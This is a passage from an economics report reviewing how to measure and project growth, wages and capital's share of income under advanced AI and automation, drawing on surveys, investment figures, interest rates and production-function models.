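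To get back to well-being, one has to know how the value of a dollar changes. Nobody can observe this directly, but saving gives a clue. People who are content to save at an interest rate r must expect an extra dollar to lose value to them at about r − δ a year, where δ is their impatience. This leads to a short formula:

growth in lifetime well-being = growth in the value of a statistical life + δ − r

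In Trammell and Jones's preliminary estimates for the United States, presented in March 2026, the value of a statistical life grew by 6.0% a year between 1940 and 2024. With impatience at 1% and an average interest rate of 4.7%, this implies that lifetime well-being grew by 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold in total. Under the usual approach, which assumes a fixed relationship between consumption and well-being, it only about doubled.

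An error of one percentage point in any of the three inputs changes the answer by one point a year. The baseline uses an interest rate one point above that on US Treasury bills. If the right rate is four points above the Treasury bill rate, lifetime well-being has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even the baseline has it falling by 0.5% a year since 1980, which is hard to believe after four decades of new medicines and the arrival of the internet. Trammell and Jones acknowledge that people may also have become more afraid of death for other reasons, such as a loss of belief in heaven.

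AI could make the calculation even harder. In the robot economy that earns 90% a year on its capital, if people discount future well-being at 2% a year, the value of a statistical life would have to rise by about 88% a year just to keep measured well-being constant. Small errors in two such large numbers could easily outweigh the measured change in well-being. The method is a promising way to judge whether people are better off, but its estimates are not yet precise enough to use in a projection.

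Trammell suggests tracking energy use to see how quickly people are using up the physical resources available to them. Energy has a natural unit, so measuring it doesn't require choosing prices. It would also reveal an industrial explosion that GDP missed because of new goods. But energy use doesn't measure whether people want what the energy makes, and greater efficiency can raise output without raising energy use.

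| Question | Most useful measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How much is a free AI service worth to its users? | GDP-B | Relies on surveys and covers one product at a time |
| Are people's lives getting better? | Value of a statistical life | Very sensitive to interest rates |
| How fast is physical activity expanding? | Energy use | Ignores what people value |
| How fast are the things people spend money on growing? | Real GDP | Depends on the path and on which goods people invent |

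Trammell accepts that real GDP might also be a fair guide to how fast the world will seem to change, if people's spending roughly follows their attention.

### The mistake of using old prices

Because chain-weighted GDP can look so strange, it is tempting to value all future output at one year's prices instead. This usually produces far more growth than the official method, and the result depends on which year one picks. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated US growth in 1998 at the prices of several different years:

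| Prices used | US growth in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

Measured at 1970 prices, economic growth in an ordinary boom year after computers became cheap would count as explosive. Computers were extremely expensive in 1970, so using that year's prices gives them enormous weight in later output. The US government switched to chain-weighting in 1996 largely to avoid this problem.

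Jones (2002), in *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*, illustrates chain-weighting with an economy that makes only computers and oranges. People always spend half their money on each. Computer output grows by 10% a year and orange output stays constant, so chain-weighted growth is always 5%. Growth measured at the first year's prices starts at 5% but climbs to 9.9% within 50 years, because computers come to make up almost all of output at those prices, even though people still spend half their money on oranges.

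The error is much larger in an economy with AI. In the two-good example, ten years of growth raise GDP by 16% if it is chain-weighted, but 330-fold if it is measured at the prices of year 14. Riedel gives the real example of transistors, which cost about $1,000 each in 1949. Factories now make almost 10²¹ a year, which would be worth nearly a trillion trillion dollars at the 1949 price. A forecaster makes the same mistake by valuing a billion future AI programmers at a programmer's salary today, because an additional programmer would be worth much less if there were already a billion.

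John Wentworth, who writes about AI, has defended using old prices for a narrower purpose. He argued that today's GDP at 1960 prices shows how crazy today's world would look to somebody from 1960, so future GDP at today's prices should show how crazy the future would look to us. Trammell replied with a hypothetical case in which caviar becomes very cheap to make and cars are built to run on it. GDP at the earlier year's prices might rise enormously, because the caviar would still be counted at its old high price, but the world would look much the same.

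Pricing today's basket of goods at future costs doesn't solve the problem either. As Riedel points out, the growth rate would end up following whichever item in the basket improved most slowly.

A safer method is to project the quantities of important goods, such as computing, housing and medical care, separately and then combine them using the spending shares expected at each date. The separate quantities remain useful because a household or government with a fixed share of a larger GDP can buy far more of some things and hardly more of others. Anyone using a growth rate from another forecast needs to check which prices it is based on, since growth of 30% a year at today's prices may be only a few percent in the official statistics.

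## Comparing a growth projection with forecasts, investment and current data

A growth formula gives an answer for any inputs, so a projection needs checking against evidence from outside the formula. That evidence includes expert forecasts, the hundreds of billions of dollars AI companies are spending, the interest rates investors set, and measurements of growth so far. Because nobody has observed full automation, the measurements can only test a projection's early years. For later years, the evidence mostly shows what people expect.

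### What experts forecast

The fullest survey comes from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents forecast US growth overall and in three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030:

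- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

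An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios leave open how widely people will use it. In this table of median forecasts for annual real GDP growth, the first figure in each cell is for 2025–2029 and the second for 2045–2049:

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.0%, 2.0% | 2.3%, 2.6% | 2.2%, 2.2% | 2.0%, 2.2% |
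| Moderate | 2.6%, 2.8% | 3.0%, 4.0% | 2.6%, 2.6% | 2.7%, 3.0% |
| Rapid | 3.3%, 3.5% | 3.7%, 5.3% | 3.7%, 4.0% | 3.5%, 4.5% |
| Overall | 2.5%, 2.5% | 2.5%, 3.0% | 2.5%, 2.5% | 2.4%, 3.0% |
| Average probability of slow, moderate, rapid | 39%, 47%, 14% | 38%, 46%, 16% | 45%, 42%, 13% | 41%, 41%, 18% |

No group's median growth forecast is close to 30%, even in the rapid scenario. Individual forecasts vary widely, though, and about a quarter of the AI experts expect growth of 10% or more in the late 2040s if progress is rapid. In the same scenario, the median economist expects the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and labor's share of output to fall to 45%.

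Economists mostly attributed their modest growth figures to slow adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited aging populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

Assigning a higher probability to rapid AI progress changes these economists' growth forecast only slightly. Weighting their median forecasts for 2025–2029 under the three scenarios by their own probabilities gives about 2.5%, the same as their overall forecast. With 60% on rapid progress, 30% on moderate and 10% on slow, the figure rises only to 3.0%. Someone who forecasts explosive growth must therefore disagree with them about what very capable AI would do to an economy.

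The economists also disagree with one another mainly about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario. Karger and colleagues attribute 16% of the total variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 to this disagreement, and 0.3% to different views about which scenario will happen. Nearly all the rest is each economist's own uncertainty. Some of the 16% may come from economists reading the scenarios differently, but the conclusion would reverse only if that explained nearly all of it.

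The survey is good evidence of what informed people expect from AI that can do most tasks. It is weaker evidence about full automation, because the last few percent of tasks can make an enormous difference to how far output can rise. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, and its pages prominently displayed past growth, which may have pulled forecasts toward it. AI has also improved since then. OpenAI's agents nearly tripled their success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours between March and the company's November report. A separate panel in February 2026 already thought rapid progress more likely, but its growth forecasts were similar.

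Economists can be worried about AI without forecasting explosive growth. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), a statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Its organizers were Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. Within days it had nearly 2,000 signatures, according to Axios.

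The statement says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this "could" bring such a transformation, but it gives no growth rate or probability. Daron Acemoglu signed it a month after repeating his forecast that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.55% in ten years. The signatures therefore show that many economists think the risk deserves preparation, but they don't show how many expect fast growth.

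### Institutional estimates and the RAND simulation

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publish figures that often appear beside AI forecasts. The IMF's figure is a forecast for the whole economy. Karger and colleagues compared their economists' figure of 2.5% with nine US forecasts for 2025–2029, including the IMF's, and eight of the nine were between 1.9% and 2.1%. These nine forecasts are baselines that start from recent trends, and they don't show how much growth the IMF would expect if AI could do most jobs.

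The OECD estimate isolates AI's contribution. Karger and colleagues cite it as an extra 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of labor productivity growth a year for ten years in countries whose industries are highly exposed to AI. A related 2024 paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief gave 0.25 to 0.6 points for total factor productivity, based on how much AI can help in each sector and allowing for sectors with little AI to hold back the total. The two ranges are not directly comparable because they measure different kinds of productivity. Adding 1.3 points to the 2% baseline would bring US growth to 3.3%, the economists' median forecast for 2025–2029 under rapid progress.

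The think tank RAND considered much more capable AI. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, simulated the years 2025 to 2045 in two imaginary worlds. In Tool World, AI only helps people do their jobs. In Agent World, AI agents can replace workers and researchers and make copies of themselves. He ran the model 1,000 times with different inputs:

| | Average annual growth | Median annual growth |
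|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

On average, agents add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. By 2045, Agent World's GDP is on average about 3.6 times Tool World's, but a few runs with very high growth raise this average. At the median growth rates, Agent World's GDP would be about 1.7 times as large.

The result depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can run. Sytsma had no direct evidence for this number, so he let it vary 1,000-fold. He assumed that each agent does the production work of one to ten people, the agents are safe, and energy does not limit their number. Tool World grows slowly, largely because the model ties it to the human population. Tool World comes out ahead in 2% of the runs, usually because agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce.

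Sytsma says his scenarios are not predictions, and the average of 3.8 points summarizes the ranges he chose. A wider range for the best agents would raise it. The simulation is more useful for finding which inputs matter. In runs where agents make up at least 90% of researchers, Agent World is growing at least 25 points faster by 2045, so a growth rate projected for nearly complete automation of research shouldn't be applied to partial automation.

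### What AI investment implies

Companies can talk about transformative AI for free, but data centers cost money. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, worked out how much more productive AI would have to become to justify the spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
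|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, billions | $155 | $150 | $226 | $381 | $755 | $1,090 |
| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The shares of US GDP are approximate because the investment is worldwide. Investment in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP.

The calculation has four steps:

1. AI equipment lasts about four years, so a quarter of it wears out each year. Investment of $155 billion in 2022 would just maintain a stock of 155/0.25 = $620 billion.
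2. If productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor b, companies want b times as much equipment. They have to buy an extra (b − 1) × $620 billion.
3. They also replace worn-out equipment for four years, the first year on the old stock and the next three on the larger one. Total investment is therefore 620 × (0.25 + b − 1 + 0.75b).
4. The five companies' investment in 2024–2027 adds up to $2,452 billion. Setting the total equal to this gives b = 2.7.

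The spending makes sense if AI-sector productivity has risen about 2.7-fold. Because the sector was only about 3% of the economy at the start, this jump adds 5% to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. With one more jump, AI adds 20% to GDP by 2030, and with two it adds 58%. Their introduction gives about 40% for two more jumps, but their detailed results give 58%. Even a 58% gain over seven years averages only 6.8% a year.

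The 5% is many times Acemoglu's estimate, but it is inferred from managers' decisions and assumes that they are right. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the boom could be a bubble, like the overbuilding of fiber-optic cable in the 1990s. The companies may also be racing for the same customers, each building for a market that only some can win. Wachter and Wachter tested this by repeating the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. The implied jump still ranged from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle, so rivalry alone doesn't explain the spending.

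The estimate is also sensitive to the 2027 figure, for which none of the companies has given formal guidance. With only the 2024–2026 figures, the same method gives a jump of about 2.0. Another problem is that an investment can be profitable without adding much to GDP. If a company spends $10 billion on AI and wins advertising from a rival, it earns a return, but the economy may produce little more than before.

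Investment is most useful as a check on a projection's timing. GATE's planner would have put $25 trillion into AI in 2025, about 66 times what these five companies spent, which helps explain why the model's growth comes so early. In May 2026, Elon Musk forecast that the economy would double in five or six years, which requires growth of 12% to 15% a year. Growth in Wachter and Wachter's most optimistic case is well below that, so current investment plans don't support Musk's forecast unless AI makes several more large jumps.

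### What interest rates imply

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today. Borrowers then have to offer higher interest to attract savings. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, concluded that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise a lot if investors expect either outcome. In the standard model of saving, the rate is

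r = δ + x + ηg

where x is the annual chance of extinction, g is growth in consumption, and δ and η again stand for impatience and the falling value of extra consumption. With δ at 2%, η at 1.5 and no extinction risk, growth of 2% gives a rate of 5%, and growth of 30% gives 47%. The first figure is already too high, since 30-year US inflation-linked bonds yield about 2.7%. Changes in interest rates are therefore more informative than their level.

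Chow and colleagues found that in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher long-term real interest rates tended to come before faster growth. This evidence is only suggestive because the periods overlap, but other tests using surveys and patents gave similar results. In an earlier online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years were low. They inferred that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

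This inference is strong against near-certainty and weak against a moderate probability. Suppose a bond pays out in 30 years, and explosive growth of 30% might begin after ten. If it does, people will be so rich by year 30 that the payment will be worth almost nothing to them. A 10% chance of this cuts the bond's price today by about 10%. Spread over 30 years, that raises its annual yield by only 0.35 percentage points:

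| Chance of explosive growth after ten years | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 100% | 28 points |

Investors could therefore take explosive growth quite seriously without an obvious effect on interest rates.

Real rates have risen. Estimates of the neutral rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, are up about one percentage point in the United States since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, added up the changes in four estimates of the neutral rate during the three-day periods around major AI releases and found that the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, so AI news does not seem to explain the rise. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of it, and they call the rest a puzzle.

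*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) looks at 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term US bond yields fell around these dates, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

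In the simplest model, this would mean that each release lowered investors' expectations of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or made them think an extreme outcome less likely. Both are strange reactions to good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI profits may go mainly to wealthy people who save a lot, or faster growth may make government debt safer. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

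The first explanation matters most for a projection, because it allows interest rates to be low while growth is very fast. In a model by Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Uncertainty can have a similar effect. Wachter and Wachter expect long-run growth of about 7% a year, but because that growth is so risky, the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point. For now, bond prices are good evidence only that investors as a group aren't sure explosive growth will come soon.

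### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

A projection should also start from an economy like the present one. These are recent US figures:

| Measure | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth | Year to the fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.2% |
| Labor productivity growth | Annual rate, 2025 baseline | 1.9% |
| Total factor productivity growth | Five-year average to 2025 | 1.0% a year |
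| AI investment by the five companies | 2026 forecast | $755 billion, twice the 2025 figure |
| Adults in the labor force | February 2026 | 62% |

Pantheon Macroeconomics, cited by Wachter and Wachter, estimates that AI investment accounted for 0.4 percentage points of the 2.2% GDP growth, or about a fifth. Without AI, companies' spending on equipment would have fallen.

This was growth from building AI. GDP includes a data center when a company builds it, whether or not anyone later finds the AI useful. Construction adds to growth only while spending keeps rising. The five companies' planned increase from $381 billion to $755 billion equals about 1.2% of US GDP. If they bought everything from American producers, this would add about 1.2 points to growth in 2026. If they then spent $755 billion again in 2027, construction would add nothing to growth that year, despite matching the record.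 A return to $381 billion would subtract about 1.2 points. (The true effects are smaller because the companies also build abroad and import many of their chips.)

Growth from using AI can continue without ever-larger investment, but it is harder to measure. An AI service that a law firm buys is an input, so GDP doesn't count its price in addition to the firm's sales. GDP rises if the firm produces more or better legal work, or if workers it no longer needs produce something elsewhere. These gains should eventually appear in productivity, but the average to 2025 shows no boom, and most companies in surveys Nicholas Bloom presented in February 2026 reported no effect so far.

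The employment data do not show a general replacement of workers either, but they do show signs of weaker employment among young people. An earlier version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The August 2026 revision found no widespread displacement but put the gap for young workers at 19%, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. AI may not be the whole cause. Karger and colleagues cite Danish research that found a similar fall for young workers, but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI.

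Ordinary growth today is weak evidence against explosive growth later. If AI's 0.4-point contribution to growth doubled every year, it would be under one point after a year but more than 6 points after four. Current data can rule out projections in which the boom should already have happened. They can also show whether growth is starting to come from using AI rather than from building the infrastructure for it. A rise in productivity growth that continued after AI investment leveled off would support a fast projection much better than another record year for data centers would.

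### Comparing forecasts that assume different AI

Many arguments about AI and growth set a very small number beside a very large one, as if two experts had answered the same question. Usually the forecasts assume different technologies:

| Forecast | What AI can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Help with under 5% of tasks, at about the level of 2023 assistants | Under 0.07 points of extra productivity growth a year |
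| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, rapid scenario | Surpass people at most tasks by 2030 | 3.5% total growth in the late 2040s |
| Sytsma, Agent World | Replace workers and researchers, and copy itself | 5.8% average total growth to 2045 |
| Robot economy with constant technology | Do every task, including making robots | 20% to 50% total growth, depending on how fast robots can build robots |

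Acemoglu's figure and the last row can both be right, because they assume different kinds of AI, and an economy could have the first kind now and the second in 2045. The second and third rows are closer to a real disagreement. Both assume very capable AI, but the economists expect slow adoption and other obstacles to delay its effects, while Sytsma mostly leaves these obstacles out.

Comparing two forecasts requires specifying what AI can do in each one, by what date, and how widely people use it. The numbers must also be in the same form, but Acemoglu's is an addition to growth and the other three are totals.

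It is better to keep growth projections with and without full automation separate than to average them, and to give each its own probability and its own estimates of wages, profits and taxes. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance that full automation will bring growth of 30% in 2045, and otherwise expects 2.5%. The average is 8%, which this person doesn't expect in either case. A government that planned for 8% would overestimate its revenue in the more likely case and be unprepared for the other.

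## Dividing output between wages and capital income

The projected average wage equals projected output per worker times labor's share of income. If labor's share falls from 60% to 10%, the average wage still rises if output per worker grows more than sixfold. Growth and labor's share both depend on how well machines can replace people, so forecasters should take both from the same model.

### A formula for capital's share

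Economists usually calculate the split with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [a · K^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, rather than between tasks. The constant a is capital's share of income when K and L are both 1. If each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output, then

capital share / labor share = a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

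Suppose capital's share is one third, so this ratio starts at 0.5, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. If σ is 2, the exponent is 0.5 and the ratio becomes 0.5 × √10, or 1.58. Capital's share is then 1.58/2.58, or 61%. Other values of σ give very different results:

| σ | Output | Capital's share | Change in wages | Change in income per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 5% | +104% | −98% |
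| 1 | 2.2 times | 33% | +115% | −78% |
| 2 | 3.0 times | 61% | +72% | −46% |
| Unlimited | 4.0 times | 83% | 0% | 0% |

When σ is 0.5, machines become so plentiful relative to workers that machine owners' total income falls by about 80%. When σ is 2, their income rises more than fivefold.

Wages rise by 72% in the σ = 2 case even though labor's share falls from 67% to 39%. As long as technology and the number of workers don't change, wages grow at 1/σ times the rate of output. If output grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year, wages grow at 15% when σ is 2 and at 3% when σ is 10.

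A falling labor share doesn't necessarily mean falling wages, though the two are often confused. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the decline in labor's share contributed about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because automation raised output by more than it lowered the share. The 16% figure is doubtful because their formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour of work, which makes the result depend on the unit used for capital. Measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would probably reverse the sign of the effect on output. They also assume competitive markets. If labor's share falls because companies gain market power, wages fall too.

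### Evidence that machines have complemented workers

Most estimates of σ are below 1, which makes capital and labor gross complements. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) reviewed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87.

The true figure may be lower. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates, which averaged 0.9. But less precise studies tended to report larger values, which suggests that researchers were more likely to publish striking results than weak ones. Correcting for this lowered the average to 0.5, and giving more weight to the better methods lowered it further to 0.3, with an upper limit of about 0.6.

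Economists cannot estimate σ from national totals alone, because a change in the mix of machines and workers might come from new technology rather than a change in wages. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, therefore compared American factories in places with different wages. They found a σ of 0.3 to 0.5 within individual plants and 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. The range for manufacturing is higher because customers also switch to plants that use fewer workers when wages rise.

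When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is below 1, adding more machines of the same kind raises labor's share of income. Yet labor's share of manufacturing income has fallen by more than 15 percentage points over several decades. Oberfield and Raval attribute the fall to changes in technology, including automation and offshoring, that reduced the demand for labor relative to capital. Projecting that the fall will continue therefore means assuming that technology will keep changing in this way.

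Recent AI has not clearly changed the trend in labor's share. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, finds that the share, when "correctly measured", has not declined since the release of ChatGPT, although the official series is at a record low.

### Piketty's opposite reading

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that wealth accumulates faster than the economy grows and that its owners receive a rising share of income. Devesh Raval explains that this prediction requires σ to be above 1. Piketty estimated σ at between 1.3 and 1.6. His main evidence was that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the middle of the twentieth century than before or since, and that capital's share of income was also lower then.

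Rognlie (2014), in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*, replied that much of the later rise in capital relative to income came from higher asset prices. If house prices double, measured wealth rises even though the number of houses hasn't changed. He also pointed out that when the return on capital falls, the return after depreciation falls by a larger proportion. If a machine's return drops from 12% to 9% and depreciation is 6% a year, the net return halves from 6% to 3%. The σ relevant to net income is therefore lower than the usual estimates, which makes Piketty's account harder to defend.

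Some evidence supports Piketty. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated σ at 1.25 by comparing countries where the price of capital goods had fallen at different speeds. Equitable Growth's *Thomas Piketty, depreciation and the elasticity of substitution* adds that when cheaper technology causes the change, Rognlie's adjustment for depreciation cannot move σ from above 1 to below it. In a reply that appears in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*, Piketty said he did not believe in "the basic neoclassical model" but used it to argue that extreme inequality was possible even on his critics' terms. However, the factory evidence and both large reviews point to a σ below 1, so within that model his explanation of the past is probably wrong.

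### Why full automation changes the answer

All these estimates describe machines that need people, unlike those in a fully automated economy. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Once machines can do every task, σ rises above 1 and capital's share can keep growing as capital accumulates.

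Partial automation is a poor guide to this change because it can push wages in the opposite direction. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can do a fraction b of tasks and people do the rest. Each time the human fraction halves, the same workers can put twice as much effort into each remaining task. If σ between tasks is 0.5, output is

Y = 1 / (b²/K + (1 − b)²/L)

as long as machines are plentiful enough that people work only on the tasks machines cannot do. Here is an example with one unit of labor and enough machines to do four units of work:

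| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 30% | 1.95 | 1.87 | 96% |
| 60% | 4 | 2.56 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.71 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5 | 1 | 20% |

Automation raises wages until about half of tasks are automated, because human effort becomes scarce where it is still needed. After that, wages fall as more and more workers compete for a shrinking set of tasks. At 80% automation, people and machines do the same work and earn the same. Building more machines delays the fall. With 16 units of machines instead of four, the wage at 80% automation is 6.25, but full automation still brings it back to 1.

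Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh fitted a similar model to economic data and found that wages first rise, then fall and stay low. The initial rise is the more reliable result. In a 2025 post on wages, Trammell points out that today's data do not determine the final level, because several equally reasonable ways of extending the same production function to full automation give different final wages.

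### When wages rise or fall

If machines can replace people perfectly, output is Y = A · K + B · L and the wage is B, the amount one more worker adds, however many machines there are. Many people expect wages to collapse instead, reasoning that nobody would pay a person well for work that a robot can do with a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Trammell replies that the kilowatt-hour would then be producing something valuable, so its price would be high. He compares full automation to a large increase in population. If a million immigrants arrive with the same skills as the locals, and people build enough extra equipment for them, wages end up where they started.

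The result depends partly on returns to scale, meaning what happens to output when all the machines and workers double. Output doubles under constant returns. It might more than double if a larger economy allows more specialization, or less than double if everyone has to share the same land. Trammell summarizes the effect of having many more machines, with technology that directly helps workers held constant:

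| Returns to scale | Machines still complement people a little | Machines replace people perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Wages could rise or fall | Wages fall |
| Constant | Wages rise | Wages could rise or fall |
| Increasing | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Wages can rise or fall in the middle row because the arrival of robots can change B. If a robot takes a lot of capital to build, the richer economy spends more of its extra capital on equipment that helps people, and wages rise. If robots are very cheap to build, wages fall.

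Scarce natural resources are the most likely cause of decreasing returns. In Trammell and Korinek's model, wages fall as output grows if capital can perfectly replace labor and no technical progress helps workers directly. If resources receive a constant 5% share of income, a thousandfold rise in output lowers wages by about 30%, and with a 30% share, the same growth lowers them by 95%. Even slight complementarity between capital and labor can reverse this. With a 5% resource share, wages rise as long as σ is below 20.

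Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* is more pessimistic about the long run, arguing that technological progress will eventually slow and leave people and machines competing for land and energy that investment cannot expand. The size of this effect depends heavily on whether the share of income going to these resources stays small. Trammell considers constant returns a reasonable approximation near today's conditions, but an economy a thousand times larger would be far from those conditions.

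New technology can also lower wages by making another use of capital more attractive. Suppose firms can produce goods with robots alone or with people and equipment, and α, the exponent on equipment, is one third. If robots become four times as productive, firms move capital into robots until equipment per worker has fallen by seven eighths, which halves wages. Wages rise only if technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as the robots do. Trammell finds that economists often miss this possibility because they assume more capital must help workers at least a little.

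### What Restrepo's result guarantees

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a more reassuring conclusion about wages. His model uses computing power instead of robots and divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, must increase for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, perhaps including hospitality and the arts, can stay fixed while everything else expands.

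Firms eventually automate all the bottleneck work. Some supplementary jobs may remain entirely human, but their wages don't rise forever. If a worker's pay exceeded the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, the employer would use computers instead. Total wages therefore have a ceiling. Output grows with the supply of computing power, so labor's share of it approaches zero.

Even so, Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. A small group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what it used to. If it could earn more there than in the wider economy, moving people there would raise total output, which is impossible in a market that already uses everyone efficiently.

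The proof has two important limits. It assumes that people in the zone don't need scarce land or energy, which they would have to buy in competition with the automated economy. It also starts from an economy in which computers do nothing. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, object that this doesn't establish that workers would gain if today's partial automation became full automation. The task example above shows how they could lose. The wage is 1 with either no automation or full automation, as Restrepo's result allows, but it would fall by 61% if the economy moved from 60% automation to full automation.

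Wages also depend on how quickly automation spreads. In Restrepo's model, firms automate gradually when computing power is scarce, and total wages keep rising. If computing power is plentiful and each new AI ability spreads at once, people with the last skills that machines lack earn very high wages until machines acquire those skills, and then their pay drops suddenly. Average wages can also rise while most people's wages fall if workers cannot move into the jobs that machines complement.

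### Does labor's share go to zero?

Under perfect replacement, labor's share is B · L / (A · K + B · L), so it approaches zero if the number of machines keeps growing. This could happen quickly. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That capacity has doubled about every ten months. At that pace, virtual workers would outnumber 4 billion human workers in about seven years, and by 100 to 1 five and a half years later. The estimate covers only chips, and many jobs would also need robots.

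Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share a great deal but argues that the share may stop at 60% or 80%. He describes two ways labor's share could fall to zero: machines could replace people perfectly, or capital could accumulate forever. Perfect replacement alone leaves the wage at a fixed level, so labor's share still approaches zero only if machines keep multiplying.

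His stronger point is that σ above 1 doesn't guarantee endless accumulation. In the example with σ at 2, suppose capital initially earns 12% a year before depreciation. Machines lose 6% of their value each year and savers require a 3% return for waiting, so they stop adding capital when its return falls to 9%. That happens when capital per worker is only 2.6 times its starting level and capital's share is 44%. But if machines become more than 2.25 times as productive, the return never falls to 9%, and accumulation can continue indefinitely.

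Albrecht thinks the required return will be much higher for AI because chips quickly become obsolete. If capital depreciates by 30% a year and savers require another 3% for waiting, it must earn 33% a year forever. That is demanding for today's economy but less so for a fully automated one, which Binder's estimates imply could earn 45% or more after physical wear. Obsolescence is also less of an obstacle than wear, because old chips lose value mainly when new chips do more for the same money, which means each dollar of savings buys more computing power.

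Scarce land could eventually stop accumulation, as Albrecht says, but labor's share could still fall. If machines can do all human work and land is a gross complement to everything else, landowners receive a growing share of income. In Trammell and Korinek's model with a constant 5% share for land, labor's share falls toward zero.

### Services that people want from people

Another objection is that buyers want a human being to provide some services. Besides childcare and sports, Korinek lists the arts, religious services and deciding what values AI should follow. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* argues that enough such jobs exist to keep labor's share from reaching zero. Restrepo doubts that the preference is always so strong. He asks whether parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked the human touch.

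Even a weak preference could matter if machine-made goods became abundant. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell gives an example in which people's well-being is

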